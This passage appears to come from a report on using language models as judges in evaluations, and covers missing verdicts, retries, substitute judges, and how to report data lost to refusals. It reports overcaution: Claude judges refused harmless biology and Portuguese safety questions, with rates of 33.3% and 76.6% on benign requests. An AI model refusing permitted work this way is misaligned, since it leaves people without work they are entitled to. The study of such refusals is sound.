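If a judge explains its reasoning before giving a verdict, a length limit can cut it off before the verdict and make an otherwise usable answer malformed. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave all their judges the same limit of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so that a tighter limit would not penalise judges that write longer answers. They did not measure how many answers a tighter limit would have cut off.

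Retrying works best when the fault lies in the run. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent some items to a judge in batches of fifty, and one batch came back with eight answers missing. They rejected the whole batch and sent it again, because later verdicts would otherwise have been matched to the wrong items. Repeating the same request did not help with the dental judges.

A substitute judge needs testing before its votes count. Weidener and colleagues kept one of their original judges on the new panel, and Palmyra's labels stood out when compared with that judge's.

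None of the four evaluations assigned replacement judges at random. Bellibatlu and colleagues did randomise which wordings went with which items, after finding that a fixed rotation in an earlier version had made the wordings correlate with the correct answers. If the pharmacy assigned cases to judges at random from the start, a difference in the judges' refusal rates would reflect the judges and not the cases. But random assignment wouldn't recover the missing verdicts, and a backup judge given only refused cases would still have an unusually sensitive set.

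The share of data lost by excluding missing verdicts varies widely. Exclusion removed 26% of Sonnet's pairs, a third of the Portuguese safety questions and 5.5% of the dental responses in the comparison on correctness. Readers can assess this loss only if the evaluator counts refusals and malformed answers separately for each judge, criterion and case, and keeps the provider's original code and the raw text. Others can also use those records to apply a different rule for missing verdicts later.

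### Why there is no general refusal rate

A case report can show that a failure happens, and sometimes why. The Portuguese evaluation is good evidence that a question alone can make a judge refuse, and the biology evaluation shows that one faulty judge can create a false finding. Neither can be used to estimate how often the pharmacy's own judges will refuse.

An average refusal rate would not be useful. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' COVID-19 task, the 25 judges together refused about 300 of 25,000 calls, or 1.2%, but 23 of them refused none and the other two refused about 5% and 25%. Averaging across different evaluations would be even less meaningful, because they count different things, such as calls, questions, scores and labels.

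The evaluations are also not a random sample of judges or subjects. In both reports of judges refusing, the judges were Claude models. That doesn't show that Claude refuses more often than other judges, because Bellibatlu and colleagues tested no OpenAI models and Menezes and colleagues used only one judge. Menezes and colleagues had refusals in their logs through eight rounds of judging without looking for them, and many other evaluators may have done the same.

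Refusal rates can also change with each new model. Weidener and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of harmless requests about biological research and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. The pharmacy would therefore need to test its judges on its own sensitive cases, and again after every update. It would also need enough cases, because even if a judge answered all of 100 randomly chosen overdose cases, its true refusal rate on such cases could still be about 3%.
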